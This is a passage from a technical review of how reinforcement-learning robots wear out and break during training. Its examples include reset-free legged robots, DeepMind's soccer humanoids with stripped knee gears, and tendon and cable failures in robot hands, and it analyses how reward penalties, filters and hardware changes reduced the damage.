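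The robot rolled onto its feet within 5 minutes and learned to stand about 20 minutes later. After an hour it moved forward with a pronking gait, in which all four legs push off together. The robot probably lands harder when pronking than in an ordinary walk, but the reward is the same for both. Wu and colleagues then pushed the robot over repeatedly with a pole. Within 10 more minutes, it could withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

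The graph of this single run marks each time the robot fell on its back. People stepped in when it reached the end of its area, but they didn't change its posture. When the robot was trained with the same reward using soft actor-critic, the algorithm that had taught the Minitaur to walk, it learned only to roll over, and someone also had to free its legs when they locked together. Reset-free learning can still need a person if the robot gets stuck.

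### Fewer pauses and more wear

The robot can spend more of each session moving when nobody has to carry it back. The table shows the estimated time in motion for each experiment, which is the number of commands *A Walk in the Park* lists divided by the number of commands per second.

| Experiment | Commands | Time moving | Training time | Share of time moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, manual resets | 160,000 | 53 minutes | 2 hours | 44% |
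| A1, *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* | 22,500 | 11 minutes | about 1 hour | 19% |
| A1, *A Walk in the Park* | 20,000 | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 83% |
| A1, *DayDreamer* | 72,000 | 60 minutes | 1 hour | 100% |

Resets account for only some of the pauses. In the 2021 experiment, training also stopped between attempts to update the policies, while in the later two the robot learned as it moved. With fewer pauses, an hour of training now puts far more load cycles on the gears than it did before.

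Unattended training could also go on much longer. If parts fail at a constant rate with a mean time between failures of M hours, the chance of a failure within T hours is

P = 1 − e^(−T/M)

For a robot with a mean time between failures of 20 hours (an invented figure), the probability of a failure is about 5 per cent in one hour and 70 per cent in a full day. Fatigue makes long runs riskier than this, because a worn part is more likely to fail than a new one. A person who is there to lift the robot may also notice a grinding gearbox or a loose screw. Robots that aren't learning can also fail often. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues quote a team whose Atlas humanoid ran for "hours or, at most, days" between failures in a 2015 robotics competition.

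Reports of damage to the A1 are brief. The malfunctions in 2021 were unexplained, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many hours of learning on hardware cause wear and may require repairs. These experiments each lasted from 20 minutes to a few hours. They show that an A1 with some cushioning can withstand that much practice, but not how it would hold up after several days.

### Limits that grow with skill

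*Grow Your Limits* states that every fall does nontrivial physical damage, and that large jumps in the target angles produce torques that can seriously damage a robot over time. The experiments used a Unitree Go1, a close relative of the A1. The reward favoured speed and an upright body, and penalised abrupt torques.

The narrow joint limits of *A Walk in the Park* had kept exploration manageable but also held back the robot's speed. With the limits removed, the real Go1 moved so aggressively that the team could not collect even a small amount of data. Their solution was a soft limit that widens as the robot learns. The algorithm improves the policy by maximising

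Q(s, a) − 10·Σ max(0, |a_i| − ε)

where Q is the estimated return and a_i is the command to joint i. Within the limit ε, the penalty is zero. If ε is 0.3 and one command is 0.5, the penalty is 2.

The limit grows a little at every step. A network predicts the robot's next state, and when its error is large, the limit shrinks by a tenth and then resumes growing. The limit also restarts its growth whenever the algorithm resets its networks to keep them able to learn. This timing is appropriate because a newly reset policy has to learn from scratch.

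On the real Go1, each method trained for about 80 minutes. The soft limit led to a top average speed of 0.62 metres per second, compared with 0.44 for the fixed one. The team also tested several alternatives in simulation:

- Clipping the commands at the growing limit, instead of penalising them, caused too many falls.
- Widening the limit without checking the prediction error also caused too many falls.
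- A fall constraint in the style of Ha and colleagues needed tens of thousands of steps before it could predict falls well. The A1 had learned to walk in 20,000.
- Putting a standard penalty on large commands into the reward produced a high return, but the robot did not move forward.

In the last result, the integrity penalty protected the hardware by preventing the robot from doing its task, because the robot could earn a good score by keeping its commands small. Smith and colleagues tested a standard form of the penalty, and a smaller weight might have worked better. Even so, the result shows that a penalty's place in the algorithm can matter as much as what it measures.

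### Faster learning and a robot in shoes

Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, reduced the training time to 8 minutes on the HoneyBadger, a 12-kilogram robot dog. They used the same speed reward as *A Walk in the Park* and added integrity terms:

r = max(r_v − 0.1·ω² − 10·θ² − 0.0003·Σ τ_j², 0)

where θ is the body's tilt and τ_j is the torque at joint j. With all 12 motors at their nominal 9 newton-metres, the torque penalty is 0.29, nearly a third of the largest possible speed reward. But the total never drops below zero. If the tilt is in radians, a lean of 18 degrees already cancels the whole speed reward, and beyond that point extra torque costs nothing. The integrity term has no immediate effect when the robot is struggling not to fall.

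In two simulated comparisons that held the reward function fixed, falls depended on the learning algorithm and on what the policy controlled. Bohlinger and colleagues compared five learning algorithms, and their own had the fewest falls and the smoothest commands. In the second comparison, a policy that set joint angles directly reached 1.5 metres per second but fell several times, while one that adjusted a prepared trotting pattern reached only about 0.75 metres per second but never fell.

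Someone had to intervene every time the HoneyBadger fell, so its training was not fully reset-free. Exploration also needed a filter, because the jittery movements of early policies put the robot at risk. The filter smoothed slow movements strongly and fast ones hardly at all, so that the robot could still react quickly.

In October 2026, *SHOES* (Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka) described a way to adapt a trained robot dog to new footwear. The algorithm keeps the original policy fixed and trains only a small add-on that changes nothing at first, so the robot never flails as it would with an untrained network. The software keeps the robot within its area by sending it towards random points inside a rectangle. When commanded to walk backward at 0.30 metres per second, a real Unitree Go2 in shoes reached 0.25 with the adapted policy, compared with 0.10 before.

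During adaptation, the reward depended only on how closely the robot matched its target speed. In simulation with four other kinds of footwear, including skates, the fall rate still dropped from 55 to 6 per cent, but the measure of abrupt commands rose by about 9 per cent. Tsuruhara and colleagues did not test whether penalizing abrupt commands would have prevented this rise.

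## DeepMind's soccer robots and their knee gears

The A1 learned to walk in minutes, but harder skills can take years of practice, which no small robot would survive. Researchers usually get around this with sim-to-real transfer, training the policy in a simulator and then running it on the physical robot. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues used this method at DeepMind to teach small humanoids to play one-against-one soccer. Their paper, *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came out as a preprint in 2023 and in *Science Robotics* in 2024. Tuomas Haarnoja had also led the first Minitaur experiment.

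DeepMind used the Robotis OP3, which is 51 centimetres tall and weighs 3.5 kilograms. It is about as tall as Leo and twice as heavy, and its 20 joints use servos from the same Dynamixel family. In simulation, one policy learned to get up from the floor, and another learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. A third policy first imitated these two and then improved by playing against earlier copies of itself. The three stages covered 912 days of simulated movement and took 10 days of computing.

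The team then copied the finished policy to the real robots, where it did no further learning. An untrained network therefore never controlled them, and most of the falls happened in simulation, but their knees still broke.

### How the knees broke

Haarnoja and colleagues attribute the broken knee gears to "highly dynamic gaits and kicks". When a foot struck the ground or the ball, the impact put too much stress on the knee. This load came from outside the motor, unlike the torque reversals in Meijdam's bench test.

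Small servos are vulnerable to such blows because of their gearing. According to *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), miniature humanoids typically need high gear ratios to get enough torque from weak motors, often at the expense of more backlash and friction. The gears also work in reverse. A blow that bends the knee has to spin the motor up to a much higher speed, and the gear teeth carry the force that does so. At the joint, the motor feels like a heavy flywheel with inertia J, and the torque on the gears is roughly

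τ = J·Δω/Δt

where Δω is the change in the knee's speed and Δt is how long the change takes. Haarnoja and colleagues set J to 0.045 kg·m² in their simulated servo. Suppose a landing changes the knee's speed by 2 radians per second within a hundredth of a second (invented figures). The gears then carry 9 newton-metres, more than twice the 4.1 that the simulated motor can produce. Limiting the motor's torque does not prevent this.

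To reduce the damage, the team added a penalty on knee torque to the reward. The new policies, trained with this penalty and a second term for staying upright, "rarely broke knee gears". The paper doesn't report how many gears broke before or after the change, or how long the robots ran between failures.

The robots had other weak points besides their knees. The team tested many prototype policies on them and modified the hardware to limit the damage. Bumpers on the front and back of the torso softened falls. New forearms replaced the original hook-shaped ones, which sometimes caught on the robot's own cables. Changes to the hips spread sideways loads more evenly to reduce fatigue breakages. The robots still needed regular maintenance because their performance deteriorated quickly, mainly because hip joints came loose or position sensors lost their calibration.

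### A simulated knee has no teeth

The simulated servo has five adjustable parameters: damping, inertia, friction, maximum torque and stiffness. Leaving out damping and friction, its torque is

τ = 21.1·(q_target − q), limited to ±4.1 newton-metres

where q is the joint angle and q_target is the angle the policy asks for. The motor reaches full torque when the target is only 11 degrees away. None of the five parameters describes backlash, the strength of a gear tooth or the number of loads it can take. A simulated knee that has landed hard a million times works as well as a new one.

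If the OP3's gears follow the fatigue curve that Meijdam assumed for Leo's, a gait that loads the knee twice as hard wears them out about 14 times as fast. The simulator doesn't model this wear, so without a torque penalty, training may even favor the harsher gait if that gait is slightly faster. Training in a simulator prevents the damage that exploration would cause on a real robot, but a harsh gait can still cause damage once the policy runs on one.

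A simulator can reproduce a robot's movements well and still get the forces wrong. The real OP3 walked 13 per cent faster than the simulated one, turned 11 per cent more slowly and kicked 5 per cent more slowly. Haarnoja and colleagues suspect that this fairly close match depends on the position controller in each servo, which corrects errors so quickly that flaws in the motor model barely affect the policy. When they let the policy control the motor current directly, it failed to transfer to the real robot. But to keep a joint on course, a position controller may need quite different torques in reality than in the simulator.

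The force of a simulated impact also depends on how the simulator models the contact between foot and floor. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) lists contact modelling as one of the four main sources of mismatch between simulated and real two-legged robots. The knee torque in the soccer reward is simulated too, so a limit of 5 newton-metres in the simulator may correspond to a different load on the real gear.

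### What the reward counted

The reward is a weighted sum. Each row of the table gives one term and its weight in the two stages that involved soccer.

| Term | Value at each step | Purpose | Weight, scoring skill | Weight, full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | +1 for a goal | Task | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conceding | −1 for an opponent's goal | Task | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed towards the ball | Metres per second | Task | 0.05 | 0.05 |
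| Forward speed | Metres per second | Task | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interference | Penalty for walking at an opponent less than 1 metre away | Task | 1 | 1 |
| Termination | −1 when on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area | Task and integrity | none | 0.5 |
| Upright | +1 below 11.5° of tilt, decreasing to 0 at 23° | Integrity | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Knee torque | Minus the torque at the knees | Integrity | 0.01 | 0.01 |

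The division into task and integrity terms is approximate. Staying upright also helps a robot play, and Haarnoja and colleagues classify the last two terms as aids to sim-to-real transfer.

The reward for getting up had a single term, which measured how closely the robot matched a series of poses from the manufacturer's get-up routine. It had no penalty on torque, but the poses steered the robot towards a stable movement in which its limbs did not collide.

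The paper's main text and supplement describe the torque term differently. In the main text, it penalises only torque peaks above 5 newton-metres, added up over time. In the supplement, it is the size of the torque at the knees, with no threshold. Since the simulated motor can produce at most 4.1 newton-metres, its own torque would not trigger the penalty in the main text, but a hard landing could. The version in the supplement also penalises ordinary effort, such as standing with bent knees.

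The penalty with the threshold is closer to how gears wear out. On Meijdam's curve, one blow of 15 newton-metres does as much damage as 33 equally long blows of 6 newton-metres. With the threshold, the large blow is penalised as much as 10 of the smaller ones, because its excess over 5 newton-metres is 10 and theirs is 1 each. Without the threshold, it is penalised as much as only two and a half. Both penalties underweight hard blows. A penalty on the square of the excess would overshoot, equating the large blow with 100 small ones, but at these two loads it would be proportionally closer to the curve.

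The weights also determine what the penalty can influence. A robot running straight at the ball at 0.57 metres per second, the speed of the final policy on the real robot, earns a reward of about 0.086 per time step from the two speed terms. At 40 time steps a second, it earns about 1.4 between landings if a foot lands every 0.4 seconds. In the supplement's version of the penalty, a blow of 15 newton-metres lasting one time step reduces the reward by 0.15, or 11 per cent of the amount earned between landings. This could well lead the algorithm to a gentler gait if that gait is nearly as fast.

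The penalty for the same blow is tiny compared with the reward for a goal. A goal is nominally worth 1,000, but it may count for less in practice because the network that predicts returns covers only values from −150 to 150. Even if a goal counted for 150, a kick that raised the chance of scoring by one percentage point would add 1.5 to the expected reward, ten times the penalty for the blow. The penalty could therefore favour softer kicks only where they were almost as likely to score. If the penalty did protect the knees, much of the benefit may have come from softer footsteps, because steps are far more frequent than kicks.

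### What protected the robots and what only helped the transfer

Besides the reward, the team used several techniques to make the policy work on real robots. One was system identification, which means adjusting a simulator until it behaves like the real machine. Haarnoja and colleagues attached a known load to a servo, moved it back and forth at various frequencies, and chose the values for five motor parameters that best reproduced the joint's recorded movement. This improves transfer from simulation to the real robot but doesn't limit the stress on the gears, because a policy trained with an accurate motor model can still break them.

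The team also used domain randomization, which varies the simulator from one attempt to the next so that the policy cannot depend on any exact value. At the start of each episode, the software drew new values for

- floor friction, from 0.5 to 1.0
- errors in the measured joint angles, up to 2.9 degrees either way
- the orientation and position of the motion sensor in the torso, by up to 2 degrees and 5 millimetres
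- an extra mass of up to 0.5 kilograms, attached somewhere on the torso
- a delay of 10 to 50 milliseconds in the sensor readings.

In addition, the simulated robot received a push on the torso every 1 to 3 seconds, lasting about a tenth of a second.

Policies trained without the random variations and pushes fell over every one or two steps on the real robot and could not score. The two techniques therefore protect the hardware as well as improving transfer, but Haarnoja and colleagues tested them together, so how much each contributes is unknown. Neither teaches the policy to reduce the load on its knees, because gear strength is not one of the quantities varied in training. A policy that has learned to withstand pushes may even stamp harder to avoid falling.

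The team also limited each joint's range to make the limbs less likely to strike one another, but left the ranges wide enough for agile movement, so some collisions remained possible. A low-pass filter gave each new command a weight of 0.2, which smoothed out jitter but still permitted high torque. If the policy moved a target by 1 radian, the filter passed on 0.2 radians at the first step, which was already enough to command the motor's full torque of 4.1 newton-metres. Rubber tiles on the real pitch softened falls.

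The upright term discouraged the robot from leaning forward. The simulated robot had learned to walk faster that way, but the real robot often fell when it leaned. The reward and the simulator both contributed to the problem, because leaning earned more reward and the simulated robot could keep its balance while doing it.

### What the torque penalty cost

Haarnoja and colleagues never measured the effect of the torque penalty by itself. They tested only the two speed terms in the reward by training policies without them. They considered the other terms necessary, either to define the task or to make the policy work on real robots.

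In the preprint, Haarnoja and colleagues wrote that policies with the torque and upright terms performed "almost as well" at scoring and defending, which suggests a slight loss. In the journal version, they wrote only that the policies performed well. The upright term probably slowed the robots somewhat, because it discouraged the forward lean that had made their gait faster. How much of the loss, if any, came from the torque term is unknown.

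Whatever damage it caused, reinforcement learning made the OP3 far more agile than the available hand-written routines did. The table gives averages over ten trials on the real robot.

| Movement | Hand-written routine | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.20 metres per second | 0.57 metres per second |
| Turning | 0.71 radians per second | 2.85 radians per second |
| Getting up | 2.52 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
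| Kicking from a standing position | 2.07 metres per second | 2.02 metres per second |
| Kicking after a run-up | not possible | 2.77 metres per second |

The turning speeds exclude attempts that ended in a fall. The learned policy fell in 3 of 13 attempts, while the hand-written routine fell in none of its 10. The learned policy turned four times as fast, but the robot may need its bumpers more often when using it.

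Haarnoja and colleagues certainly learned that they needed the torque penalty by breaking robots, since the simulator could not have revealed it. It is less clear how they chose the penalty's weight. They tuned all the weights in what they call an extensive search, but don't say whether broken gears were among the results they compared. They also don't explain the threshold of 5 newton-metres. A search purely in simulation could show how much a given weight reduces torque and goals scored, but not how much torque a gear can withstand. Finding that out requires breaking gears, although a bench test like Meijdam's could do so without a whole robot.

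They also suggest that constrained learning might work better than a weighted sum. An engineer could then specify an acceptable load on the knees directly, without deciding how to weigh gear damage against goals scored.

Of the cases with broken gears, this one most strongly suggests that the reward was to blame. The task stayed the same, the untrained policy explored only in simulation, and breakages became rare after the team changed the reward. The robots still played well afterwards, so soccer did not require the heaviest blows to the knee. But the comparison was informal. The upright term presumably also reduced falls, and the team had changed the hardware too. The same facts would also fit if the problem was that the simulator did not include gears that break. If a stripped gear had ended the simulated episode, the original reward might have been enough, because the robot would have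 lost the chance to score.

### The same kind of robot, learning on hardware

Bloesch, Humplik and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Real Robot Learning in the Wild*, had already trained the same kind of small two-legged robot to walk directly on hardware rather than in simulation. The paper shares several authors with the soccer paper. Two robots in different places practised at the same time and pooled their data, and the policy also received images from the robot's camera. Bloesch and colleagues believe theirs was the first neural network of this kind to learn two-legged walking on a real robot.

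A gait that loosens a hip makes a physical robot walk worse and earn less reward, an effect that a simulator leaves out. As with the Open Ant, though, the reward drops only after the damage has occurred.

Learning on hardware also makes it harder to penalize high joint torque. Bloesch and colleagues calculated their rewards entirely from sensors on the robot, so they didn't need tracking cameras in the room. But cheap servos like the OP3's generally have no torque sensors. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* explains that motor current is a poor substitute because friction in the gears distorts the relation between current and torque. A simulator calculates the torque at every joint, so the soccer team could penalize a load that their real robots could not measure directly. Motion sensors on the feet, which that 2025 paper adds for a different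 purpose, might at least register hard landings.

Bloesch and colleagues stress that their robots needed minimal human intervention. As with the A1, this describes the work people had to do, not the wear on the robots.

The larger obstacle is the amount of practice. The scoring skill alone took 580 days of simulated movement, which would take two real robots sharing their data 290 days without a pause. The soccer policy was so sensitive to the battery's charge that each charge lasted only 5 to 10 minutes. Even at 10 minutes per charge, the two robots would need more than 80,000 charges in total. Even a part that lasts for weeks would need replacing many times. Haarnoja and colleagues accept that training on hardware can lead to better performance, but note that concerns about safety and data have so far limited what robots can learn this way.

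### Heat and footsteps in a costume

Disney's Olaf robot, a walking version of the snowman from *Frozen*, was trained with integrity terms for both heat and impact. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, trained it to follow an animator's reference movements. The robot's head is large and its neck is slim, so small motors have to hold up a heavy load, and the costume traps their heat.

The danger here comes from the task and the robot's design, but much depends on the pose. The torque needed to hold up the head, like that in a standing robot's knee, grows with the sine of the angle of lean, and the heat grows roughly with the square of the torque. Leaning the head at 15 degrees instead of 30 therefore cuts the heat by about 73 per cent. A reward can train the policy to lean the head less than the animation does when the motor gets too hot.

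Müller and colleagues added rewards for keeping the motor temperatures within bounds and gave the policy the temperatures as an extra input. The policy can therefore follow the animation closely while the neck is cool and ease off as it warms up. Without the temperatures, it would have to treat cool and hot motors alike, and either hold back all the time or risk overheating. An engineer can also start a simulated episode with the motor already hot, so that the consequences of a bad pose appear within the few seconds the episode lasts.

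Müller and colleagues added the impact term for a different reason. Olaf's feet made harsh noises when they hit the ground, which would spoil the illusion, and the added rewards noticeably reduced them. Softer footsteps probably spare the leg gears too, since the same collision causes both the noise and the load. If so, the engineers could judge by listening whether the rewards were protecting the gears, without waiting for one to break.

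## Robot hands and arms under long training

A robot hand bolted to a frame isn't exposed to falls or hard footsteps, two of the main causes of damage to walking robots. Hands and arms still break, because fingers knock against objects, tendons and cables wear, and some research groups have kept the robots running for months.

### The Shadow Hand's wrist and tendons

The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 joints. Twenty motors in its base pull 40 tendons, one for each direction of pull. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at OpenAI used the hand to turn a block in its palm to one requested orientation after another.

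The team trained the policy entirely in a randomised simulation, as DeepMind later did with its soccer robots, so an untrained network never moved the real hand. The reward at each step was

r_t = d_t − d_(t+1)

where d_t is the angle between the block's orientation and the target. The policy also earned 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block. No term described the condition of the hand.

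Hardware breakage was still one of the team's main difficulties. The joint that tilts the wrist up and down broke most often, probably because it carries the largest load. The hand also dropped the block most often when tilting the wrist down.

The team therefore trained another policy with this wrist joint locked. On the real hand, it averaged 26.4 rotations in a row, compared with 18.8 for the original policy, and handled the block more deliberately. With ten trials each, the difference could be due to chance. But the hand could do the task with the joint locked, so the original policy was moving its most fragile joint more than the task required, and the reward did nothing to discourage this. A penalty on wrist movement might have had a similar effect, although even a locked wrist has to hold up the hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues don't say whether the wrist broke less often once it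 was locked, or how many hours the hand ran between breakages.

The real hand had two protections outside the reward. A moving average smoothed the commands because abrupt changes could harm the robot. The motor controller also clipped every target angle to the joint's valid range.

### Longer-lived tendons

A year later, the same group taught the hand to solve a Rubik's cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). They left the reward's structure unchanged and dealt with the breakages mostly by changing the hardware. They worked with the manufacturer to strengthen parts that had broken, and moved the cables for the fingertip lights inside the hand so the cables would wear less.

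They also fitted a larger pulley at the wrist. A tendon turns a joint with torque

τ = F·r

where F is the tension in the tendon and r is the radius of the pulley. The larger the pulley, the less tension the tendon needs for the same torque. The new pulley made the wrist tendon last more than three times as long as usual. If tendons followed the fatigue curve that Meijdam assumed for Leo's aluminium gears, a pulley one third larger would be enough to triple their life. The hand's tendons are polymer fibre, so this only illustrates how a modest change in load can greatly extend a part's life. Better tensioners extended the life of the finger tendons by a factor of five to ten.

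These gains did not depend on a gentler policy or a new reward term, which suggests the original tendon routing was too weak for this much use, whatever controlled the hand. A gentler policy might also have extended the tendons' life.

The team also manually set each motor's maximum torque to the lowest value that still let the hand reliably reach a series of commanded positions. This prevented breakages better than their automatic methods and kept the policy's performance more consistent.

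### Fourteen thousand hours of practice

In *ROBEL*, Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report their robots' hours of use, a figure the 2018 account of the Shadow Hand omits. They designed two cheap robots for learning directly on hardware: D'Claw, a three-fingered hand with nine motors, and D'Kitty, a four-legged walker with twelve. D'Claw costs about $3,500 and takes four hours to build. Both use Dynamixel servos, as do Leo and the soccer robots.

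The table shows approximate usage over 12 months at two sites. The last column divides the training hours by the number of broken motors.

| Site | Training hours | Motors bought | Motors broken | Hours per broken motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 150 | 19 | 474 |
| B | 5,000 | 40 | 10 | 500 |
| Both | 14,000 | 190 | 29 | 483 |

The two sites had nearly the same failure rate. The figures combine both types of robot and include the development period, and Ahn and colleagues describe the finished design as much more reliable. A finished D'Claw may therefore run more than 483 hours between motor failures.

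Leo's gearboxes lasted about five minutes when it learned from scratch, nearly 6,000 times less than D'Claw. The comparison is rough because the robots used different servos and control methods. D'Claw's policies set target positions for the joints, while Leo's set motor voltages. D'Claw's fingers are also much lighter than a robot that has to carry its own weight. D'Claw's record still fits Meijdam's conclusion that falls and footsteps caused most of the damage to Leo. D'Claw also begins with random movements when it learns from scratch, but its base is fixed and it never lands on its joints.

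The most common maintenance problem was loose screws, which Ahn and colleagues attributed to vibration from repeated collisions. They treated motor failures as routine. The robots are modular, so a broken motor is easy to replace, and the manufacturer can repair it.

### Successful policies that exceed the limits

Ahn and colleagues also counted how often the robots came close to harming themselves. Their software registers a violation when a joint is near the end of its range, moves too fast or draws too much current. For speed, the count at each step is

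s_velocity = Σ 1(|θ̇_i| > α_i)

where θ̇_i is the speed of joint i, α_i is its limit, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. A joint slightly over the limit counts as much as one at twice the limit.

In one task, D'Claw had to keep an object turning at a steady speed. Two learning algorithms produced policies that succeeded, but with many violations. The counts did not enter the reward, which was

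r = −5·|Δ| − ‖θ_nominal − θ‖ − ‖θ̇‖ + 10·1(|Δ| < 0.25) + 50·1(|Δ| < 0.1)

Here Δ is the object's distance from its moving target angle in radians, θ contains the joint angles, and θ_nominal is a default pose. The second and third terms are integrity terms that discourage extreme poses and fast movements. But when the object is within 0.1 radians of the target, the two bonuses add 60 per step, while moving all nine joints at 2 radians per second subtracts only 6. The reward doesn't penalize motor current, so a finger that presses hard against the object without moving gets no penalty for the force it applies.

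This supports the view that the reward allowed harmful behaviour. However, a violation is a warning sign rather than damage, and Ahn and colleagues counted violations during training, when exploration would also have caused some. They propose counting a policy as successful only if it completes the task without violations.

### Burning cables on the Allegro Hand

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, repeated OpenAI's block-turning task on the Allegro Hand, a four-fingered hand that costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. They too trained the policy entirely in simulation. Their reward had three integrity terms:

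r_integrity = −0.001·‖a‖² − 0.25·‖q_t − q_(t−1)‖² − 0.003·‖v‖²

where a is the policy's command, q_t contains the target angles of the 16 joints, and v contains the joint speeds. The terms penalise large commands, abrupt changes in the targets and fast finger movements.

The policy needed a low-pass filter as well as these penalties to be safe for the real hand. The filter smoothed the commands, giving each new command a weight that the team reduced from 0.2 to 0.15 during training. On the real hand, a weight of 0.1 worked best. Handa and colleagues explain that this setting balanced agility against stability and kept the hardware from breaking and the motor cables from burning.

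After a sudden change in the policy's command, a filter with a weight of 0.15 needs about 14 steps to deliver 90 per cent of the change, and one with a weight of 0.1 needs about 22. The lower weight makes the fingers react more slowly, but they speed up and slow down less violently. The motors probably draw less current as a result, which keeps the cables cooler.

The reward may have failed to prevent the problem because the penalties were too small. If the targets are in radians, a one-radian jump in one joint incurs a penalty of 0.25, while turning the cube to its target earns 250, enough to offset a thousand such jumps. Or the simulator may have underestimated the currents in the real motors. Larger penalties might have solved the first problem, but the team would have had to retrain the policy, whereas changing the filter takes seconds.

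According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), later work on turning objects in the hand has continued to rely on training in simulation. The survey also describes Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function and an evolutionary search improves it. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts in 83 per cent of 29 test environments. However, a search that measures rewards only by simulated performance will never reveal that a hand needs protection, because cables don't burn in simulation.

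### How wear changes the learning problem

Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the robot responds to commands in the same way throughout training. In mathematical terms, there is a fixed probability

p(s′ | s, a)

of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. On a physical robot, this probability also depends on the condition of the parts, w:

p(s′ | s, a, w)

The value of w changes as the robot practises, and the policy usually doesn't receive it as an input.

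Suppose a finger's tendon has 1 degree of slack, so the finger moves 1 degree less than commanded whenever it changes direction. A command to reverse and bend by 5 degrees then moves it by 4. After weeks of use, the slack has grown to 3 degrees, and the same command moves the finger by only 2. Many algorithms learn from stored experience. If half of that experience comes from the new hand and half from the worn one, the average movement for this command is 3 degrees, which is wrong for both. An algorithm that uses this average will command 6 degrees to produce a movement of 4, and the worn finger will move by only 3.

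The error is harmless if the policy can correct it at the next step, which comes a twelfth of a second later on the Shadow Hand. It matters more when a block is balanced on its edge and about to fall. A repair can also change the hand more abruptly than wear does. In this example, a new tendon brings the slack back to 1 degree overnight, and a policy that has adapted to the worn tendon moves the finger too far.

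Changing the hand can have a large effect on how well a policy performs. At OpenAI, Akkaya and colleagues reran the exact 2018 policy on the 2019 hand. The table gives the number of consecutive successful rotations, up to a maximum of 50, over ten trials on the real robot.

| Policy | Hand | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy | 2018 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Same 2018 policy | 2019 | 4.0 | 2 |
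| New policy, random variations chosen by hand | 2019 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, random variations widened automatically | 2019 | 13.3 | 11.5 |

Akkaya and colleagues presume that the old policy did worse because both the physical setup and the simulator had changed. The physical setup is the likelier reason, because a new simulator can't affect how a finished policy performs on a real hand. The physical changes included new pulleys and tensioners, more rubber on the fingertips and a larger frame for the cameras. The result shows that a policy can depend on details of the hand that a repair might alter, but it is not evidence of wear, since most of the changes were improvements.

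The last two policies trained for the same amount of time but differed in how widely the simulated hand and block varied. The automatic method started with a single simulated hand and widened the variations whenever the policy performed well. After much longer training with this method, a policy averaged 32 rotations. Handa and colleagues used a similar method and mention day-to-day wear as one reason. By the end of training, the joint stiffness of their simulated hand ranged from 0.3 to about 3.5 times normal.

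Both teams also gave their policies a memory, which lets a policy infer the condition of the hand from how the hand responds. In 10,000 simulated trials, Akkaya and colleagues studied what happened when one randomly chosen joint stopped moving partway through. The chance of failure jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted without further training. The policy never did quite as well as one that had started the trial with the broken joint, and neither did as well as with an intact hand.

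On a real robot, a policy that can work around a failed joint keeps running, so the other joints may have to do more work, and engineers are less likely to notice the problem from the success rate. OpenAI's team invested in real-time hardware monitoring to find such problems sooner.

Wear also makes experiments harder to interpret. If one policy completes all its trials before another starts, the second runs on a more worn hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore alternated between policies in one of their comparisons, in case the hand changed during the tests. They collected some of their other results on different dates because the hand kept breaking, and it often behaved differently after a repair.

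### Worn grippers on a fleet of arms

Wear affected a whole group of robots in the experiment described in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016). Between 6 and 14 arms at a time practised picking up objects. Each had seven joints, a two-fingered gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera. Their attempts trained a shared neural network to predict whether a movement would lead to a successful grasp.

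The grippers wore unevenly over several months of data collection. By the end, they differed visibly in shape, so the same closing movement could hold an object on one arm and drop it on another.

Pooling the data made these differences a kind of natural randomisation. The network had to learn movements that worked with both fresh and worn grippers, much as OpenAI's policy had to work with many simulated hands. The network also received camera images, which might have let it adjust to a worn gripper in view. A policy that receives only joint angles would have to infer the wear from failed grasps.

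Wear on the grippers affected grasping gradually, unlike a snapped tendon or a burnt cable. A worn finger may hold objects less firmly long before it breaks, so a reward for successful grasps partly reflects the gripper's condition.

### Limits on movement and force

An arm is strong enough to damage its own wrist or gripper by pressing against a table, so engineers usually limit the policy's commands before they reach the motors. Besides joint limits like those on the walking robots, an arm can have velocity limits, which cap its speed, and workspace limits, which keep the gripper in a region where it has room to move.

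Suppose a policy controls the height of an arm's gripper ten times a second. The gripper is 5 centimetres above a table, and the policy asks it to move down by 4. The velocity limit is 0.25 metres per second, or 2.5 centimetres per step, and the workspace ends 3 centimetres above the table. The safety layer calculates the new target height as

z = max(3, 5 − min(4, 2.5)) = max(3, 2.5) = 3 centimetres

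The velocity limit first reduces the movement from 4 centimetres to 2.5, and the workspace limit then reduces it to 2. (These numbers are invented.)

Any command to move down by 2 centimetres or more would have had the same result. The policy may therefore keep commanding 4 centimetres, since the larger command doesn't reduce its reward. This does no harm while the limits are in place, but the policy could be dangerous if someone later removes them. A small penalty on the part of each command that the safety layer cuts off would make such commands less likely.

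Limits on position don't control force. Suppose the gripper holds a rod that sticks out 4 centimetres below it. The rod hits the table when the gripper is still 1 centimetre above its permitted minimum, and the arm keeps trying to reach its target. If the controller acts like a spring with stiffness K, the force on the wrist and fingers, once everything has come to rest, is

F = K·Δx

where Δx is the remaining distance to the target. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the last centimetre produces 20 newtons. With a stiffness of 200, it produces only 2.

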